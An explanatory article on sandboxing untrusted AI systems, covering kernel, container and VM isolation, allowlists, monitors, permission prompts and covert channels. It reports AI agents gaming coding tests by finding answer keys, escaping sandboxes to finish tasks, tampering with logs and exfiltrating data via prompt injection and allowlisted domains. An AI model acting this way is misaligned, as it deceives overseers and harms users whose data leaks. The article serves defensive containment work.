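# Containing untrusted AI systems in sandboxes with soft boundaries

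## What containing an untrusted AI system means

In AI safety, containment is the practice of running an AI system inside a restricted computing environment, so that people can use or study the system while it has little power to affect anything else. This environment, called a sandbox, limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Browsers and phones have long run ordinary programs this way, mostly to limit the damage from bugs and malicious code. An AI system is harder to contain because it may write software, plan over many steps and argue with its supervisors, who may have no good way to tell whether its goals, beliefs and reasoning are sound. If they can't tell, the system counts as untrusted, even if nobody has ever caught it doing harm.

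*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses containers for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. It defines a container as something that prevents the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeps people's observations of the system accurate.

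Containment must also keep the system from interfering with the tests, the monitoring systems and the hardware. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that physically disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect any of these. If a system can edit the record of its own behaviour, its developers may release it because of a test result it has falsified. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

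The 2016 paper sets six requirements for a container. Babcock's slides, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published, give them in short form:

- no unexpected channels in or out;
- accurate log files and debugging information;
- reliable tripwires, meaning alarms that go off when the system does something forbidden;
- reproducible execution, so that researchers can run the same episode again and see the same behaviour;
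- secure reset, so that nothing from one run survives into the next unless someone wants it to;
- isolation of tests from one another.

According to the slides, the container also runs only the code its operators want, where they want it. Most of this list describes what a laboratory needs, and only the first item is about escape.

### Where the problem came from

The containment problem is much older than the AI systems it now applies to. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program can hurt the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Besides writing a file or sending a message, the program could leak data by encoding a few bits in the bill it presents, or by varying the load it puts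 on the machine, which is a covert channel (one not intended for communication).

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program at all. This is sufficient, but he called it "quite impractical" because it rules out even innocuous requests to the operating system, which can also leak. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others, provided that each of them is either confined too or trusted by the customer. Where closing a channel is too impractical, the customer can limit how much information it carries and accept some leakage. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975, writing that closing the covert channel brings "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University, 2007). The central trade-off in modern AI containment, accepting some leakage in return for some use, was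 thus already recognised half a century ago. MIRI (2014) later cited covert channels as a case where researchers had made useful progress on a security problem decades ahead of time.

Lampson noted that a customer who received bad work could at least point to the wrong outputs. That reassurance does not carry over well to AI. Someone who asks a capable AI system for a proof or a large program may be unable to tell whether the output is wrong, so bad work can go unnoticed, as a leak can.

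The other half of the tradition comes from malware analysis, in which security researchers run hostile code in a sandbox that imitates a real desktop so that they can watch it misbehave. This is an everyday example of the observational half of Babcock's definition. The comparison is limited because most malware follows a plan its author fixed beforehand, while an AI system can work out a new plan from what it finds inside the sandbox.

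The idea of putting an AI "in a box" developed separately, among people thinking about machines smarter than any human. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered the proposal to keep an AI on sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmers, and objected that the programmers would be the weak point. To support this, he played the AI in private chats of at least two hours with people who were sure they could refuse to release him, and some of them released him. He kept the conversations secret and fairly described the results of these few role-played chats as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

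*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) formally defined the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol that Yampolskiy thought might delay harm from a superintelligent system. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed boxing among the methods for restricting what an AI can do, which he distinguished from methods for shaping its goals. The EA Forum's list of restrictive methods also includes incentives, tripwires and "stunting", which means deliberately limiting the system's abilities.

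Hardly anyone in this literature expected a box to hold a superintelligence permanently. Babcock and colleagues say that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test systems while researchers develop more robust safety properties, such as a willingness to accept correction. IAI's essay *The AI containment problem* expresses only the hope that containment will give researchers a little more time.

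Early writers on containment pictured an AI far more intelligent than humans that could communicate only through a text terminal. Today, companies mostly contain commercial products that write code and work on people's files, in sandboxes that allow far more interaction with the outside.

### How a system becomes untrustworthy

A system can be corrupted at almost any stage, most familiarly through a flawed reward. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and training makes whatever scores well more frequent, including behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of a program playing a Mario game. Anthropic's engineering post of May 2026, *How we contain Claude across products*, describes more recent cases, in which Claude models searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test and recognised a benchmark in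 order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic does not trace these cases to a particular reward, but they are what one would expect from a system that has learned to pursue high scores rather than the skill the scores are meant to measure.

Poisoning a model's training data or tampering with the model is a more deliberate way to make it misbehave. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to behave badly only when a certain trigger appeared. It also reviews experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on narrow harmful material changed a model's behaviour well outside that material. The researchers did this to study it, but anyone else who could alter the training data or the finished model might do the same without disclosing it.

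A sound model can also go wrong at runtime because of what it reads. Web pages, documents and tool results may contain an attacker's instructions, and the model may follow them. This is usually called prompt injection. The instructions can also come through the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a routine-looking set of instructions that included sending out login credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from Claude's own user, so nothing about it looked wrong to the model.

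AI agents can also influence one another. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies goals and ideologies that spread through groups of AI agents when one agent openly persuades another. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models played repeated three-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the others but all lose if everyone does it. Agents with no special instructions drifted toward anti-social play, and repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. These are small games, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to agents doing real work, but it suggests that a boundary may be weak if it consists of telling the system to behave.

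Whether a restart removes corruption depends on where the corruption is. Training on a reward or a poisoned dataset changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a restart leaves those changes in place. Hostile input and the influence of other agents change only the context, the text the model is currently working from. *Collective Loss of Control* treats accumulated context as something that can sustain unsafe behaviour even when the weights stay fixed. A secure reset clears the context, but if the harmful text was saved in a memory file, the agent reloads it at every start. Anthropic lists this among its growing concerns.

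All of this applies to a system still in training, in some ways more strongly. Such a system already runs code and uses tools, and its dispositions are still changing, so last month's test results may no longer apply. If it finds a way out of the sandbox that raises its score, training will reinforce that behavior like any other success, so the system can learn to escape repeatedly. Developers also cannot wait for testing to show that containment is necessary, because, as *The AGI Containment Problem* argues, testing a system of human-level intelligence may itself be unsafe, since many goals would give it a reason to tamper with the test.

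Often nobody knows which of these causes is responsible. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the motives behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Containment doesn't depend on knowing the cause. For example, credentials kept out of the sandbox can't be taken from it, no matter who or what tries to take them.

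### Hard and soft boundaries

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs. Partway through a task, it may turn out to need a package, a bundle of ready-made code that programmers share through public websites.

A hard boundary is a limit that should hold whatever the system intends, because there is no permitted way across it. Here it means no network access, so the agent can't fetch the package or send anything out. The cloud version of Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, works roughly like this by default. A setup phase with network access installs the packages the user has specified, and then the agent starts work offline. This works well until the agent needs something nobody listed, and then it must manage without it or fail.

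A soft boundary lets the system cross under certain conditions, so it holds only with some probability. A soft boundary can handle a download in at least four ways.

The operators can use an allowlist, which lets the agent reach approved sites and blocks the rest. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of about seventy domains that programmers commonly use, and an option to block most kinds of request that would send data out. The agent can get the package it needs, but it can also reach everything else on those domains. They include github.com, where anyone can post, and OpenAI warns that untrusted content of this sort may carry hidden instructions. Even if the software enforces the list perfectly, the list relies on the assumption that approved sites are harmless, which is only sometimes true.

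A monitor, which can be a program or a second model, can inspect each action and stop the suspicious ones. Anthropic uses one in its coding agent, Claude Code, and says it catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviours before they execute. Overeager behaviour is a mild test, and a system that was trying to get past the monitor would presumably be caught less often.

A person can also decide whether to allow a request. In Claude Code, a request to reach a new domain brings up a permission prompt, though Anthropic also provides a setting that blocks unlisted domains automatically. Users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts of all kinds. That rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, since most requests may have deserved approval, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests people refuse. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more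 of them.

The simplest way to restrict an AI system is to instruct it, for example, to install packages only from the official source. But this depends entirely on the system's willingness to comply, which is in doubt when the system is untrusted. OpenAI explains in its documentation that a sandbox lets users trust enforced limits and not just the agent's intentions.

Real products combine hard and soft limits. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox sends all network traffic through a checkpoint outside the sandbox, which allows traffic to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The rule that traffic has no other way out is hard, and the exceptions are soft. A limit that is hard by design can still fail if a bug in the software that enforces it opens a path that nobody permitted.

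Boundaries also differ in permeability, the amount of information and action they let through in each direction. Even the offline agent's boundary is permeable, because its finished code comes out. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a setup near the low end of the scale, an AI that only answers questions, and only with "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Inward permeability is harder to limit because, as Armstrong notes, the system can learn a good deal about the people asking from their questions.

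Low permeability does not guarantee low risk, because a single permitted action may be very powerful. A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage, and expected harm is very roughly the product of the two. It reports that better training and safeguards have been lowering the likelihood, while each new ability and permission increases the blast radius. Small choices about access can reduce the blast radius. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database may leak its contents but cannot destroy them.

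### Ways a contained system affects the outside

An untrusted AI system can most obviously get out of a sandbox through code and networks. It might exploit a flaw in the sandbox or misuse a connection that its operators left open. Babcock and colleagues worried that it might also leave a dormant copy of itself in a device's firmware. The system might also reach other AI systems. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved in the July 2026 incident, and they communicated even though each was in a separate sandbox. Code also leaves the sandbox with permission whenever a developer takes what the agent has written and runs it elsewhere.

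Even with the network closed, a contained system can affect the world through its answers, because people ask for them in order to act on them. Armstrong imagines a system that, without escaping, supplies brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside, or gives answers that slowly steer human development in a direction it chooses.

An AI system can also get out of its sandbox by persuading someone who reads its answers to widen its access. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore treat this as one of the two basic challenges of boxing, along with stopping the system from acting on the world directly. Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2002, and improving the sandbox software cannot solve it.

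Institutions change last and most slowly. Armstrong warned that an AI could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did. A similar process has happened on a smaller scale at Anthropic, which says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine, and the company's developers are more productive for it. People widened the boundary for sensible reasons, without any failure of the boundary itself, and narrowing it again would now make them less productive.

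## How a virtual environment isolates a program

A program can read a disk only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls the memory, disks and network, so it can carry out the request or refuse it. If an AI agent writes a program that tries to open a file containing its user's passwords, what stops the program depends on how the operators have isolated it. Their options range from adding a few rules to the kernel to running the program on a separate computer with no network.

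### From process limits to disconnected machines

With process limits, the program runs directly on the user's operating system, and the kernel checks its requests against a list of rules. Linux offers Landlock, which can confine a program to certain folders, and seccomp, which blocks chosen types of system call. If the program tries to open the password file and that file is outside the permitted folders, the kernel returns an error. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents built from these two mechanisms. The kernel enforces every rule that can be set in advance, and a small supervising program decides cases that depend on details known only at run time, such as the address a program is trying to contact. The sandbox gave the right answer in all ten of the paper's checks, though these tested ordinary requests and not determined attacks.

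The weakness is that the program still makes system calls to the kernel that runs everything else on the machine. A bug in any permitted call might let the program take over the kernel, and the rules would then no longer restrict it. gVisor's developers, who build a competing kind of sandbox, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Narrower rules help, but operators have to fit them to each program, and nobody knows in advance what programs an agent will write. Wang and Zheng assume the host's kernel is sound, and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from different customers.

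A container gives the program its own view of the machine, with a separate file tree and a separate list of running programs. The password file is normally absent from that tree, so a request for it fails. But all the containers on the machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One of them came from a flaw in the tool that starts containers. The flaw exposed the host's files, so isolation also depends on that tool being free of serious bugs.

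gVisor adds a second kernel. A component called the Sentry, which is an ordinary program as far as the host is concerned, imitates the Linux kernel and receives every system call that the sandboxed program makes. The Sentry cannot open the host's files directly. It asks a helper process called the Gofer, which has somewhat more access and opens only files that the operators have exposed. (An optional mode does let the Sentry open files itself.) No system call passes straight through to the host, so an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The price is that gVisor offers only those features of Linux that its developers have rewritten, and some programs do not run.

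Luis Cardoso's guide, summarised in Willison's (2026) *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, also covers language runtimes such as WebAssembly. These confine a program within the software that executes it, and the program can open a file only if the runtime provides a function to do so.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, on what looks like a separate computer. If the program asks for the password file, the guest kernel looks for it on a virtual disk and doesn't find it. If the program asks for a file that is there, the guest kernel requests blocks from the virtual disk, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, reads them from the file that stands in for the disk. A hypervisor uses special processor features to keep the guest inside its own memory. An agent that has taken over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or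 the hardware to get out.

Small and full virtual machines differ mainly in how many devices the host imitates for them. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built to run short jobs, provides a disk and a network connection but no USB or graphics processor, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). For a full virtual machine, the host may imitate all the devices of an ordinary PC. This lets the machine run more software but doesn't clearly make it safer, because each imitated device adds code on the host that handles input from the guest.

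Whether virtual machines isolate better than gVisor is also disputed. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor lower because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the code behind virtual devices can be more complex than a system call, and that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system safe. Firecracker also relies on the host's operating system, since its hypervisor is part of Linux. Moore and Zenla count the whole host kernel among the things that must work. Still, gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, and ranking them higher seems a reasonable default for operators who haven't examined a particular setup.

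Virtual machines on one computer share its processor and memory chips, and one program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how the hardware behaves. gVisor's developers say their software generally gives no protection against these side channels, and virtual machines do not reliably solve the problem either. Putting the agent on a separate computer removes most of this sharing. The agent can then search only that computer's disk, and must send a request over the network to reach a password file elsewhere. Isolation then depends on whether the server that answers and the network equipment in between are secure. Moore and Zenla report that renting a whole machine from Amazon starts at over $4 an hour, against less than one cent for the smallest virtual one, although the whole machine is far more powerful. Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for AI, would instead give the model its own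 processor cores.

Physical disconnection also removes the network, so the agent can't retrieve files from other machines. People then carry data in and out, usually on storage devices, and a device can hold a harmful file system that exploits the kernel reading it. Disconnection leaves any logs and monitoring software on the agent's computer exposed, so operators have to combine it with one of the other methods.

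### The trusted computing base

A boundary's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. For a container, this includes the host's kernel, the container software and the processor. "Trusted" means only that the boundary depends on these parts, whether or not there is good reason to be confident in them.

Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* for keeping this base small. Software engineers estimate one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines. Even if programmers have improved since that estimate, such a system must have thousands of bugs. Heiser cites about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. seL4 is a microkernel, so it keeps only the most basic functions in privileged mode and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines and would have 10 to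 36 bugs at the same rate.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of small kernels, since any one machine uses only part of Linux and many bugs are useless to an attacker. But operators have to find and fix every usable flaw, because an untrusted system needs only one, and they are much more likely to succeed in ten thousand lines of code than in ten million. Small size doesn't guarantee security, however, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems that also use microkernels.

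### What a proof about a kernel covers

People can formally verify a kernel as small as seL4 by writing a mathematical proof that it matches its specification and having a computer check every step.

seL4 has no file system, so a request to open a file works differently there. The program sends a message to another program that manages files. The kernel delivers the message only if the sender holds a capability, a token of permission, for that communication channel. If the operators never gave the agent's program this capability, it cannot even ask for the password file.

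The main proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as the specification describes. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that, under the specification, one program cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.

According to Heiser, the first of these proofs took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives the total effort as about 22 person-years. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the effort. This makes it infeasible to verify a kernel like Linux by the same method.

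seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every kind of unverified code within the kernel. This is their own account of their own system, but it is the pattern one would expect if the proof works, with the bugs turning up where the proof does not reach.

The proof does not cover hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, including that the processor works to its specification and that nobody has tampered with it. The proof also assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. The proof of secrecy does not cover timing, so a program like the one Lampson imagined in 1973 might still leak data from a verified kernel by varying the load on the machine. The proofs also currently apply only to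 a single processor core, while most modern computers have several.

Isolation also depends on how the system is configured. The kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given, so if the operators mistakenly let two programs that should be isolated write to each other's memory, the kernel will allow it. For some setups, seL4's developers provide a tool that configures the system and proves that the result matches a written description, but the description itself can still be flawed.

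The proof also leaves out the software around the kernel, including device drivers, file systems and network software. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a security system on seL4 that does not use the fully verified configuration and includes unverified drivers and start-up code. The kernel can isolate such components, so a faulty driver need not crash the others. But if the agent has permission to contact the file manager, a bug in the file manager could expose the passwords even when the kernel works correctly.

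An agent running on seL4 could in principle use ordinary Linux tools, because seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine. Heiser's examples of seL4 in use are mostly drones, cars and other specialised equipment, and he admits that the system has been hard to build on.

### What isolation costs

*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a tiny web server took to start and send its first reply under several kinds of isolation on one machine. The median was 3.3 milliseconds for an ordinary process, 161 for gVisor and 1,055 for Firecracker. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started, cut its time to 69 milliseconds.

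Reported startup times for the same software vary widely because researchers time different things, so comparisons are safest within one study. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) reports just over 150 milliseconds to boot a new Firecracker machine, while Moore and Zenla measured 2.4 seconds for the complete start of a container inside one. Moore and Zenla work for a company that sells a rival product, so this report includes only their figures for other people's software.

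| Method | What handles a request to open a file | What it shares with the host | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Host kernel, with a list of rules | Kernel and hardware | 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container | Host kernel, within a separate file tree | Kernel and hardware | 0.57 s (Moore and Zenla) |
| gVisor | Sentry, then Gofer and host kernel | Host kernel, indirectly, and hardware | 0.16 s (Segarra and colleagues); 0.68 s (Moore and Zenla) |
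| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Guest kernel, then monitor and host kernel | Hypervisor, monitor and hardware | 1.06 s, or 0.07 s from a snapshot (Segarra and colleagues); 2.4 s (Moore and Zenla) |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with more imitated devices | The same | Not measured in these studies |
| Separate computer | Its own kernel and disk | Network | Not measured in these studies |
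| Disconnected computer | Its own kernel and disk | Only what people carry across | Not measured in these studies |

Once a program is running, isolation barely slows pure calculation. In Moore and Zenla's test with prime numbers, an ordinary container, gVisor and Kata (which puts each container in a small virtual machine) performed within half a percent of one another. The slowdown comes when a program asks the system for something. In the tests by Segarra and colleagues, a round trip to a running server took 121 microseconds for a plain process, 240 for Firecracker and 387 for gVisor, even though gVisor started faster than Firecracker.

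For an AI agent, these delays are often small compared with the time the model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents running under gVisor in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each network connection and a 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

Start-up time matters more, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If each command gets a fresh environment, nothing from one can corrupt the next, but each has to wait for its environment to start. Wang and Zheng found that a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the standard container software, as in their own sandbox. Segarra and colleagues replayed a real record of cloud requests with a fresh environment for every request, and projected that the same load would need one server with plain processes, 100 with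 Firecracker and 500 with gVisor. They call this a slightly pathological case, since cloud companies normally reuse environments.

Much of the delay in starting a virtual machine comes from booting a full Linux system and setting up its network, and the hardware boundary adds relatively little. Nanvix, designed by Segarra and colleagues, puts each program in a virtual machine with a very small kernel and sends its file and network requests to a second, shared virtual machine. When the second machine is already running, a new program starts and replies in about 7 milliseconds. Developers have to recompile their programs to use Nanvix, which is still an early prototype.

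Isolation can also reduce compatibility. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes that run coding agents in small virtual machines on Apple computers. Two of them, including the paper's own, passed 19 of 23 tests of things a developer might want to do, and the other three passed 12 each.

### Anthropic's three designs

The designs Anthropic described in May 2026 use three of these methods, each for a different kind of user. In all three, the sandbox confines the code that Claude runs, while the model runs on servers elsewhere.

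In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Because the code does not run on the user's computer, it cannot read a password file stored there, but Claude also cannot work directly on the user's files.

Claude Code has to work on a developer's own machine, so Anthropic builds its sandbox from the operating system's process limits. Programs in the sandbox can read files, can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. A program may therefore be able to open the password file unless someone has also restricted reading, and the main protection is that it has nowhere to send the contents. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless approval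 can get a command run without it.

Anthropic built the third product, Cowork, for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is dangerous. It uses a full virtual machine that can access only two folders on the computer, one the user has chosen and one for settings. Login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Two of the machine's six main protections operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work even if Claude took complete control of the guest.

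At first the whole agent, apart from the model, ran inside this virtual machine. Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. The company says this changed security very little, since the virtual machine still confines the code. But the software that handles Claude's output now runs on the user's computer, where a bug could do more damage. Companies also can't use their usual security software to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

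Across all three products, Anthropic found that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held, while components it had built itself failed. In one case, its own network filter let a program send a user's files to an attacker's account because the address was on the allowlist. In three others, an attacker's code could run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder, because Claude Code had already processed the folder's settings. Anthropic's explanation is that skilled attackers have tested the standard software for years, while hardly anyone had tested the new parts.

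This evidence comes from a handful of incidents at one company, and attackers may have tried the easier targets first. Anthropic also mentions that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but it does not describe the sandbox. The good record of standard software therefore does not show that an agent will always stay inside.

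## What the boundary must let through

A sandbox that nothing could enter or leave would be very safe, but nobody could give the system inside it instructions or files, or see its results. Every useful sandbox therefore has permitted channels, which are routes across the boundary that its operators leave open on purpose. A coding agent usually also needs software packages, a way to log in to other services and storage that outlasts a single task. These channels deserve at least as much attention as the isolation around them. In two of the incidents that Anthropic says taught it the most about containment, data left through a permitted channel.

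### How operators control the openings

Operators can make a folder visible inside a sandbox without giving the system full control of it. In Cowork, they can let Claude only read the files, read and write them, or read and write but not delete them. As with a read-only database, Claude might still use another opening to leak what it has read. The software that enforces these modes must also check a file's actual location before allowing access, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it.

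Many tasks require a login. If the agent holds a user's password, any program in the sandbox may be able to copy it for later use. Cowork gives its virtual machine a temporary credential, called a token, instead of the user's own credentials. The token covers one session, permits less than the user's login, and can be revoked without affecting that login. A stolen token is much less useful than a stolen password, but the agent can still misuse whatever the token permits during the session.

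Software packages and outside tools may contain harmful code, and they can also carry prompt injections. Developers usually guard against harmful code by pinning a package's version, verifying its signature and reviewing its source, but these precautions don't catch a hidden instruction in a document that a trusted tool retrieves later. Anthropic adds that users can pin the version of a tool installed on their own computer, but a tool on someone else's server can change at any time after they approve it. The company advises people to try unreviewed tools on fake data first.

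Much of this traffic passes through a proxy, a program that receives requests and decides which ones to forward. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can have a small, fast model inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it. This adds a delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to reading the logs afterwards, because once a malicious tool result has led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

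Results have to leave the sandbox, but operators can restrict their form. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues warn that a system asked for images might hide messages in them, or data that exploits a flaw in the software that processes them. Plain text avoids the risk of such exploits and makes hiding messages somewhat harder. The paper classes a system that may only answer multiple-choice questions as "heavy" containment. Such a system would have difficulty persuading anyone to let it out, but it would also be much less useful and much harder to study.

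### What an approved destination permits

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address must be on its allowlist. Those servers also store files for anyone with an account, and Anthropic's network filter checked only where data was being sent, so an attacker with an account could receive a user's files. Claude followed instructions hidden in one of the user's files, and data was exfiltrated even though, according to Anthropic, the sandbox "worked perfectly." An outside party reported the flaw to Anthropic.

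Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places that were safe to contact. An operator who approves a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a package has also approved uploading files, posting comments and everything else the site offers. The number of entries on an allowlist is a poor measure of how strict it is, because one large general-purpose site may permit more than dozens of sites that only serve documents. A site's owners can also add functions after an operator has approved it.

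Anthropic repaired the flaw with a proxy that checks a request's credential as well as its destination. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the session's own token, so an attacker's credential no longer works. Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork can be identified only there. On the servers, they look like any other customer's. But a program that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy too.

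The same approach would be hard to apply to a whole allowlist. Anthropic knows exactly what its own servers can do, but few operators could write equally precise rules for each of the seventy or so domains on OpenAI's ready-made list. OpenAI also offers a cruder option that works on all of them, which is to block most kinds of request that send data. Even this leaves a small outward channel, because a download request reveals to the receiving server what the agent asked for and when. Operators who can't accept that have to copy the packages into the sandbox beforehand.

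### Covert channels and their capacity

In Lampson's examples, the leak through the bill uses a legitimate channel, which is an output the program is supposed to produce. The leak through the machine's load uses a covert channel. He also described storage channels, which are files and other stored data that the program can write and somebody else can read.

Suppose a program keeps the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leaves it idle for one second to signal a 0. A second program on the same machine can time its own work and read one bit per second. If other programs also use the processor, some bits will arrive wrong, and the sender has to repeat bits or use an error-correcting code. This noise lowers the channel's capacity, the number of bits per second it can carry reliably, but not to zero. Lampson noted that a suitable code gets the information through as long as the program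 has some effect on the machine, however small.

In principle, operators could close this channel by making the load look the same whatever the program does. They would have to slow the program down or have the machine perform pointless disk operations, which is the performance penalty that Lipner described. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. To close the covert channels, they would first have to find them all, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system of even moderate complexity. Guaranteeing zero leakage would therefore greatly reduce performance and be hard to verify, while engineers can check a limit on capacity by measuring the channels they know about.

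The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, gives figures for acceptable leak rates. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel of more than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak even if they can't prevent it.

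Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected that a slow channel only postpones a leak. In one of their examples, a channel is so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit of usable information per second. A spy could still learn the answer to a secret yes-or-no question in just under twelve days. In another example, the channel delivers one bit about every seventeen minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the spy receives the same answer repeatedly, he can be 99% sure of it after about five hours.

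Proctor and Neumann accepted slow channels in a few cases, for example where the information will no longer be secret by the time it gets out. Otherwise they wanted designers to eliminate the hardware sharing that creates the channels. If a computer divides its resources among programs according to demand, each program can notice how much the others are using. Giving every program a fixed share prevents this but wastes whatever a program doesn't use. Proctor and Neumann preferred to connect many separate computers, each of which handles data at only one level of secrecy.

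Their objection seems right for small secrets, and the Orange Book's limits seem reasonable for large ones. A covert channel also needs a reader at the other end. This was usually a second hostile program, which a spy had to install. For an AI system, the reader could be another copy of the same model, and operators themselves often run many copies on the same hardware.

### Storage shared between sandboxes

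Two sandboxed systems can communicate much more easily through shared storage than through processor load. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but has no network access, and another has network access but can't read the records. Each arrangement is reasonable on its own, but if both agents can use the same folder, the first can leave the records there and the second can send them out. Together they are in effect one agent with access to both the records and the network, and they can do damage that neither could do alone. The second agent can also copy harmful instructions from a web page into the folder, where the first will read them.

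A shared folder is the most obvious link between two sandboxes, but they might also share a store of downloaded packages, a database, a log or a project's code. Anthropic staff nearly created such a link by accident. After the exercise in which Claude sent out login credentials, somebody posted the successful instructions in the company's internal chat for discussion. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read that chat. Anthropic then added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked it up. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, agents communicated with one another despite being in separate sandboxes.

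Storage can also carry information from one run of a system to the next. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect a customer's data and hand it over when the program's owner called it. Deleting files may not be enough. Babcock and colleagues mention that a system might read deleted files from a disk's free space.

A program can leak information through a shared file even if it has permission only to read it. Many systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open. Lampson showed that a program on such a system can send a signal by opening and closing a file, because other programs can tell whether the file is in use. His remedy was to let the program read a private copy, so that no other program can tell when it is reading. The same remedy works for sandboxes in general. A trusted process gives each sandbox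 its own copy of whatever it needs, and the operators wipe the storage afterwards.

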